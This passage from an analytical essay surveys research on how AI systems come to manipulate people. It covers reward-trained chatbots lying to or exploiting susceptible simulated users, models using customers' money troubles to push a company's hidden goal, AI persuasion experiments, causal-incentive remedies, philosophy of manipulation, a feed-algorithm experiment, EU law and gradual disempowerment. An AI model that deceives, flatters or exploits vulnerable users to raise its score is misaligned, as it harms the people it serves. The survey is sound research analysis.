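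The obvious remedies did not work well. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Adding standard safety data improved the therapy chatbot's results on safety tests but made little difference to its behaviour, even when three-quarters of the training data was safety data. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, tests for flattery and toxic language couldn't distinguish the manipulative chatbot from the original.

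No real users took part. In the main version, the model also read a description of each user that hinted at whether they were gullible, though the researchers report that the result held without this hint. The experiment shows what training can produce when some users are gullible, but not how many such users there are.

Later work suggests that the result depends a good deal on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models on three of the 2024 settings, with half of the simulated users susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models learned to exploit those users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one. In the general advice and political settings, larger models exploited them more,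 with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

The role the researchers gave the model explains part of this. When they told the general adviser that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Larger models seem better at following a clear cue to be careful, but also at detecting from someone's tone that they want validation. Safety training helped too, since two mid-sized models without it exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest models with it. But Eshuijs and colleagues couldn't predict from a model's answers before training how it would behave afterwards. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading systems, and their users were simulated as well.

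Competition for customers or votes can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, while instructing them to stay truthful. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, but only from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The same training reduced the other model's share from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. So training for an audience's approval often makes a model less honest, but not always, and sometimes only slightly.

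All these experiments trained models on simulated approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what real users approve of. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where both Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

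However, among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers use during training to predict which answers people would prefer. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it didn't reliably give lower scores to the risky ones. These results show that approval from real users can favour answers that leave people worse off. They don't show that training caused the risky conversations, and some people may want to hand over their decisions. *Position* (2026), which argues for building language models around people's well-being, calls flattery a predictable result of rewarding approval, and mentions updates that OpenAI withdrew because they flattered users too much.

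A model can also use someone's weakness to pursue a goal without further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models secret instructions from the company running the chat. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without secret instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

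Across 540 everyday decisions, 14 of the 15 models pushed the company's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine openly available models, an instruction that named only the outcome the company wanted increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was no issue. The models supplied the method themselves. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's choice in no more than 2.1 per cent of its replies, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

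### How persuasive AI systems are

An incentive to influence people would matter less if AI systems were bad at it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, and distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative methods from how well those methods work. The studies above are mostly about how often models use them. The best evidence on how well AI systems can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

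In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The chats usually lasted about 15 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Human persuaders who were ordinary members of the public could win £10, and the others could win up to £1,000.

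| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much further AI moved people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Many later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured within each experiment. The lead vanished only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

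In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to professional canvassers, whose firm used to raise money for the charity, raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so a friend or a doctor might do better than the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their AI systems to persuade, so their results don't show that a system would try to persuade anyone in pursuit of some other goal. But current systems can influence opinions, at least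 for a while, so they could do it if it would raise their scores.

### Drawing the incentive

It is hard to train manipulation out of a model that gains by it, so designers might do better to remove the incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this, which begins by using a causal influence diagram to find where the incentive comes from.

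This is a drawing of what affects what. One kind of point stands for the agent's action, another for its score, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. For the commuter bridge, the important chains are

site → lorries' journey times → hours saved

site → commuters' routes → hours saved.

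An agent has a control incentive over something if influencing it would help the agent reach its goal. More exactly, suppose the agent acts as it normally would, but commuters take the routes they would have taken if it had built the bridge elsewhere. If this would change the agent's expected score, it has a control incentive over their routes. This is similar to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, which also involves working out what would happen if an outcome no longer depended on the action.

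The diagram gives a quick way to rule out such incentives, whatever the numbers are. When the agent makes a single decision, a control incentive over something is possible if and only if the arrows lead from the action through that thing to the score. Such a path doesn't prove that there is an incentive, because the numbers might make the effect worthless.

In the freight bridge example, commuters change their routes, but their routes don't affect the score, so the planner has no incentive to influence them. The same is true of the news service as long as its editors judge stories by importance. Readers' tastes change, but the editors' score doesn't depend on them. If the owner starts judging editors by clicks, the stories they publish can affect their score by changing readers' tastes, which in turn affect clicks. The editors then have a possible incentive to change what readers like, even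 if they go on publishing the same kinds of story for a while.

### Scoring an action as if people had not changed

Designers could try to fix the score by adding a reward for changing people in good ways. Farquhar and colleagues think this is a bad idea for what they call delicate parts of the world, where it is hard to say what we want and deliberate attempts to influence things can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have, and even fewer would want a powerful system to promote those beliefs.

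Instead of rewarding the right beliefs, they propose scoring each action as if it had no effect on beliefs. The designer first picks a default action, such as showing everyone the news in order of publication, and estimates what people's beliefs would be if the agent took it. The agent then compares its real options on the assumption that beliefs will be like that whatever it does. In simplified notation, the ordinary score of an action *a* is

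E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))],

and the corrected score is

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))].

*U* is the agent's score and *Z* is the delicate part of the world. *Z*(*a*) is what that part would be like after the action *a*, and *Z*(*ā*) is what it would be like after the default action, *ā*. The second formula is a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects of an action that reach the score by permitted paths. The rest of the world still changes with *a*. With drivers' switching to trains held at zero, the second formula gives Bridge A 100 hours and Bridge B 90.

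Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path would bring a reward of 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can push the person into a river, which brings no reward in itself but clears the short path.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Score with the person held on the path |
|---|---|---|
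| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Try the short path | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

An ordinary agent barges, but the corrected agent takes the long path because it calculates as if the person would still be in the way after it barged. In this example, a penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, since barging would then give a total of −1. The correction is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

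If the person falls into the river by accident, the corrected agent takes the short path and gets its 10. The default now starts from the person's actual position in the water, so the agent can respond to a change it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want. A bus company should be free to add buses when people give up their cars, even if we don't want it to make them afraid to drive.

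The example also shows how little the correction requires of an agent. The agent walks past someone in a river, and nothing in its score gives it a reason to help. Adding a penalty for having a person in the water wouldn't make it more careful where it walked, because it would still calculate as if its actions couldn't affect where the person was. The correction therefore differs seriously from double effect, which requires agents to look for ways to avoid side effects. A planner who holds commuters' reactions at their default can't use those reactions to fill a street with customers, but also can't foresee that a site will empty a street.

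### The recommender simulation

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system chose an article for each user and scored a point if the user clicked on it. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in the type of article the system had shown them. From time to time, copies of the best-scoring systems replaced the worst.

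An ordinary system in this simulation gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they thought it was fine for a service to win loyalty by being good. They tried three defaults for preferences: they stay as they started, they change as they would under random recommendations, or each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

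All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and no clear effect on loyalty. The default based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. But none of them stopped the drift. Preferences drifted even when a system recommended articles at random, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate system also shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes them faster than a random one does, even with no incentive to change them.

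### What the remedy depends on

The designer needs a default they can justify. Farquhar and colleagues think the soundest choice is to estimate what would happen under some trustworthy policy, though it is easier to assume that people will stay as they are. Suppose a news service has already given its readers a taste for conflict. If the default assumes they will keep that taste, the corrected system has no incentive to strengthen it but will continue to cater to it. The default could instead be what readers would have liked had the service never existed, but nobody can say with much confidence what that is.

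The designer also needs to know what causes what. If the causal diagram leaves something out, the agent may still have an incentive to influence it. A system that treats beliefs as delicate but not moods could still raise its score by making people anxious. Even with the right diagram, designers can't measure these path-specific effects by experiment alone once the effects extend over several steps, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They also have to observe whatever they treat as delicate, at least in part, which is hard when it is a belief. An inaccurate estimate of the default can make the agent perform badly, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does.

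Somebody also has to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical decision. For example, if a tutoring program is scored on how much its pupils understand, and the designer holds their understanding at its default, every lesson gets the same score and the program has no incentive to teach. The designer could let the program try to change pupils' grasp of algebra but not their opinion of the program. It is much less clear how to make that division for a program that teaches history.

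Finally, the delicate part of the world has to be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable thing to a puzzle box. The box opens easily if someone presses the right spots, but fumbling with it, or even using it as a mallet, won't open it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions.

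The persuasion experiments give this some support. Most of the effect of one conversation with a highly persuasive AI had worn off after several months, even though the AI had been trying to change people's minds. But people may talk to an assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The simulated users were not stable at all, because the simulation's designers assumed that people like whatever they see. Nobody can establish stability in general, so designers would have to check it for each kind of influence.

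### Why aim can matter to a consequentialist

Stability gives consequentialists a reason to care about aim, even if they think it has no moral importance in itself. Suppose a news service can choose among 1,000 front pages, and ten of them would make a reader so anxious that she kept clicking. An editor who chooses for reasons unrelated to anxiety has a 1 per cent chance of picking one of the ten. If those ten get the most clicks, an optimiser that chooses for clicks will pick one every time. Aiming for clicks therefore makes a harmful choice 100 times as likely, even though the available pages are the same.

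So a consequentialist can object to a system that aims at people's reactions without claiming that the aiming itself is wrong, because a powerful search will find the rare action that harms people if harming them raises the score. This fits the 2024 experiments, where training found the 2 per cent of users who could be misled to raise the score. It also answers the complaint that refusing to count people's reactions only keeps the planner blameless, since the refusal may prevent a good deal of harm. The objection is weaker when an agent has few options, and it disappears when the reactions that raise the score are also good for people, as when drivers are happy to switch to the train.

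It also depends on the editor's reasons being unrelated to the harm. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who happens to be most interested in the articles that would radicalise him. A service that chose articles only for their interest, with his beliefs held at their default, would have no incentive to radicalise him but would do it anyway. Influence like this can also build up across a whole society, as in what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment, and removing the control incentive would do nothing to stop it.

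## Harmful influence that nobody intended

The news service in the fourth case unintentionally gave its readers a taste for conflict. Their satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence in the service's favour than it looks, though the editors could cite it if someone complained. They could say that readers like the service as it is, and that many would cancel if it went back to long reports.

### The fox and the grapes

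In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, which are desires that have adjusted to what is available. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This makes the fox different from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less.

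In *Sour Grapes*, Elster used adaptive preferences to criticise the utilitarian view that we should satisfy people's desires. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, that view implies that he loses nothing by not getting them. Elster objects that if desires adapted completely, people would be satisfied whatever we did, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. He also objects that satisfying an adapted desire doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

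The first objection applies directly to the news service. Suppose readers rate two kinds of news out of ten.

| | Long reports | Stories about conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Readers after ten years of long reports | 8 | 3 |
| Readers after ten years of conflict | 2 | 8 |

The service's readers will come to prefer whichever kind it publishes and rate it 8. They would have been just as happy with the opposite policy, so their happiness isn't evidence that the editors chose well.

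Contentment can also hide serious harm. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) discusses two examples from India that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about. Vasanti had spent years in an abusive marriage and thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. Women in Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished, and the hunger was bad for them even though they sincerely accepted their condition. They didn't think they were malnourished until a government programme raised the subject.

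Not every adapted preference is suspect. Someone who moves to a town without a theatre and takes up hill walking has adapted to her surroundings, but there is nothing wrong with her love of walking. Perhaps we should ask whether people still approve of a preference once they know how they got it. The walker would, while a reader might be dismayed to learn what ten years of quarrels had done to his attention. But this test works badly for Vasanti, because whatever gave her her attitude might also lead her to approve of it.

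The philosopher David Enoch looks instead at what causes such preferences. He thinks they are suspect when an injustice explains them in the right way. In one of his examples, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar with nothing to do except play a piano, and she comes to love playing. Klenk answers that she would have come to love it in similar circumstances without any injustice, so there is nothing wrong with her new passion. Enoch's view works well for Vasanti, but we can't use it to decide whether the news service did anything wrong, because we would have to know whether it had treated its readers unjustly before we could call their new tastes suspect.

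### Manipulation as carelessness

The editors are clearly not manipulators under accounts of manipulation that require intent. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings, which the editors did not try to do. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, and the word "targets" suggests intent.

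Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are easier to recognise by what they don't care about. On the definition that Klenk gave in 2021, one agent sets out to manipulate another if and only if

1. the agent aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. the agent disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other has to do, think or feel it.

A salesman who would use any pitch that worked meets both conditions, even if the pitch he settles on happens to be true. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes as talk that shows no concern for the truth. Unlike a liar, who wants to say something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A manipulator therefore doesn't need to bear ill will or want to deceive.

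In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because many manipulators plan carefully. He also judges manipulation by the function of the influence instead of the manipulator's aim. For example, YouTube's recommendation system selects videos to keep people watching, not because the videos give them a good reason to watch. Klenk counts this as manipulative whatever the designers intended.

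Even this wider account doesn't cover the news service. The editors want people to know about important events, and they choose stories that give readers reasons to care about those events. Giving readers a taste for conflict is neither the aim nor the function of their choices, so Klenk's first condition isn't met. If the owner replaced the editors with a program that picked whatever kept people reading, the program would be manipulating readers into reading on, but any taste for conflict they developed could still be a side effect.

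An obvious objection is that this definition counts too many things as manipulation. Most sellers don't care whether an advertisement shows buyers their reasons for buying, and parents often get small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk accepts that these cases are manipulation, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But then calling a recommendation system manipulative doesn't show that anyone should stop using it. He also acknowledges the risk of a definition that covers too many generative AI systems.

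It may also be impossible to find a manipulator. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is emergent, more like collective action than one person's scheme. A company could still be at fault for running such a system without checking how it affected people. The editors might be at fault in the same way, even though they manipulated nobody.

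### Recklessness, negligence and foresight

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of fault. Someone intends a harm if the harm is their goal or a means to their goal. They are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk of harm. They are negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would take, even if the risk never occurred to them.

Suppose one news service intends to make its readers impatient, and prints quarrels to do so, because impatient readers click on more advertisements. A second is reckless if it has a study showing that its format damages readers' attention but keeps the format because a redesign would be inconvenient. A third is probably negligent if it has never checked for this damage, although it records how far people read and could have found out in an afternoon. A village newsletter might have the same effect without being at fault, because it had no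 way of knowing.

Does greater foresight raise the duty of care? A well-known rule from American law is useful here. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to omit a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm.

Suppose a news service plans twenty redesigns, and one of them, nobody knows which, will do its readers £1,000,000 worth of harm. A safeguard would prevent this but costs £80,000 per redesign. Without a forecast, each redesign has a 5 per cent chance of being the harmful one, so its expected harm is £50,000 and the service may skip the safeguard. A perfect forecast would identify the harmful redesign. The service would then have a duty it didn't have before, to pay for the safeguard on that redesign, but could still skip it on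 the other nineteen.

This does not reward agents for staying ignorant, because a forecast is also a precaution. If one costs only £10,000, the service is negligent not to get it. A powerful agent can therefore rarely excuse itself by saying that it didn't know. Even the doctrine of double effect would require it to look for a less harmful design.

Hand's rule is harder to apply to changed tastes than to runaway barges. Readers who now enjoy conflict may report no loss, so somebody has to decide whether the change harmed them and how much. Predicting how every redesign would change each reader would also require a service to watch its readers closely, and would give it more power over them. But estimates for readers as a group would usually be enough to show that a redesign was doing damage.

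### A field experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that bears on how much a service can change people without trying to persuade them of anything in particular. The researchers ran it on the social media platform X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added other posts and changed the order. The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

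This was two experiments. About 1,200 people had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched to the algorithmic one. The other 3,800 or so had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them switched to the chronological one. The table shows the results for the people who started on the chronological feed.

| | Assigned to stay on the chronological feed | Assigned to the algorithmic feed |
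|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm on didn't detectably change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. Switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

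The difference may come from whom people chose to follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did (17.1 per cent of all posts against 14.6) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7). People who moved to it started following conservative activists. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, this also changed the chronological feed, which contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore continues to see accounts it led them to follow.

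There are other possible explanations. People who had picked the chronological feed for themselves may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The experiment also can't show whether anyone at X wanted to change people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that the platform's 2016 algorithm, under different owners, already favoured right-wing content.

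The results suggest that opinions about current events can shift slightly within weeks, while party loyalty is harder to change. The University of St.Gallen, one researcher's employer, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change. Nobody tested how long the new opinions lasted. A feed has an advantage over the AI persuaders whose influence had mostly worn off after several months, because it can change whom people listen to every day. A careful company would test a feed before releasing it, since switching it off later may not undo the effect.

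### Whether any design is neutral

The chronological feed isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that every system people interact with affects their preferences, so designers have to take responsibility for how those preferences form.

A large body of research in psychology and the social sciences shows that people have preferences at several levels, from a momentary wish to keep scrolling to lasting values such as fairness, and that these can conflict. Preferences also change with age, hunger and stress, and people form them partly by acting. After a difficult choice, for example, people often value the chosen option more than they did before and the rejected one less. The way a researcher asks people what they want can also affect the answer, since they may rank options differently when asked to choose than when asked to name a price.

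We can state the central claim in simple notation. Write *p*ₜ for what someone wants at a given time, *w*ₜ for their circumstances and *a*ₜ for what the system does. What they want next is

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*p*ₜ, *w*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

A designer who tries only to satisfy people's present preferences ignores that *p* changes. A designer who says that changes in people's tastes are not a designer's concern assumes that *a* does not affect those tastes. Kanwal and Tran reject both assumptions. They want designers to keep changes in people's preferences within limits, so that people's values remain coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection.

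They are probably right that perfect neutrality is impossible, so designers can't excuse a familiar design by saying it has no effect. But some designs influence people much more than others, and the impossibility of neutrality doesn't justify any particular influence, just as the need to put something at eye level didn't justify every cafeteria layout.

The proposed remedy is riskier. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to give systems no reason to change delicate things such as political beliefs, whereas Kanwal and Tran want designers to oversee how people's values develop. A company that did this badly could come to resemble Lewis's conditioners. Asking what people would accept on reflection gives only limited protection, because a system that changes what they want may also change what they would accept. A more modest duty would be to measure how a system changes people, publish the results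 and give users a real alternative, so that designers could answer for their influence without deciding what everyone should value.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

European law already makes companies answer for some effects they didn't intend. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers systems that influence people subliminally, or by methods that are deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". Distorting people's behaviour can be either "the objective, or the effect" of using such a system, in the wording that the legal blog Inside Privacy quotes. The ban applies only if the system does this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have,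 and if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The law firm Arthur Cox concludes that the ban doesn't require intention, because an effect is enough. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads it the same way, and adds that lawmakers broadened the European Commission's original proposal. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go a little further. According to the law firm Freshfields, they require only that the distorting effect be likely or possible, judged objectively from the circumstances and the knowledge and information available. This is close to a negligence standard. The Commission notes that its guidelines aren't binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

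A company can break the ban without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, but only if its system uses one of the listed techniques, so the ban is narrower than the phrase "or the effect" suggests. The therapy chatbots that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users would be a plausible example if a company released them. A court would have to decide whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative when training produced it and no person chose it.

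The ban is less likely to cover X's feed, because ranking posts isn't obviously a subliminal or deceptive technique, and a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in political opinion isn't obviously a significant harm. It doesn't cover the news service's human editors at all, because they aren't an AI system.

### Losing influence through many separate decisions

A ban on particular systems also can't prevent harm that comes from thousands of individually acceptable ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures in this way, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

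Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that these institutions serve people fairly well at present. People deliberately steer the institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's work, and the researchers think this dependence matters more than we realise, because we have never seen what happens without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms therefore need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers.

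Suppose AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply. Each firm has a reason to replace its staff, and firms that refuse lose business to competitors that automate. As wages shrink, people's spending has less effect on what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use politics to protect their economic position. People might still be rich but have less and less say, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues think this could even end in human extinction.

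People can lose most of their influence through many small decisions, even if none of those decisions is about their influence. If fifty separate decisions each removed 2 per cent of whatever influence a city's residents still had, the residents would be left with 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, of their original influence.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller version of the problem, in which rival booking assistants in San Francisco make phantom reservations to be sure of getting their users a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done what its owner wanted. The story is fictional, but the paper also cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep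 prices above the competitive level without communicating.

A critic can reply that people would notice they were losing influence and still have the legal power to stop it. People don't need a job to vote or own property. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their support, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. If AI systems did what people asked, citizens could also use them to detect the loss early and organise against it.

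This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But retired people live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their position is weak evidence about a country that needs almost nobody to work. Kulveit and colleagues also answer that firms would use their economic power to influence politics while citizens tried to use politics to restrain the firms. It is hard to say who would win. The figures for wages and spending show how much the economy relies on people now, but not how quickly that might change.

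It is also unclear what any single firm owes people here. If one firm refused to replace its accountants, it would hardly slow the process and might go out of business, so Hand's rule would excuse nearly every firm considered alone. It is more reasonable to ask firms to accept rules that also bind their competitors, and not to use their profits to block such rules. Governments and the largest AI companies have a heavier duty because they can best see the combined effect of all the separate decisions. They are like the planner, who had a forecast for the whole street when each shopper knew about only one lost customer.
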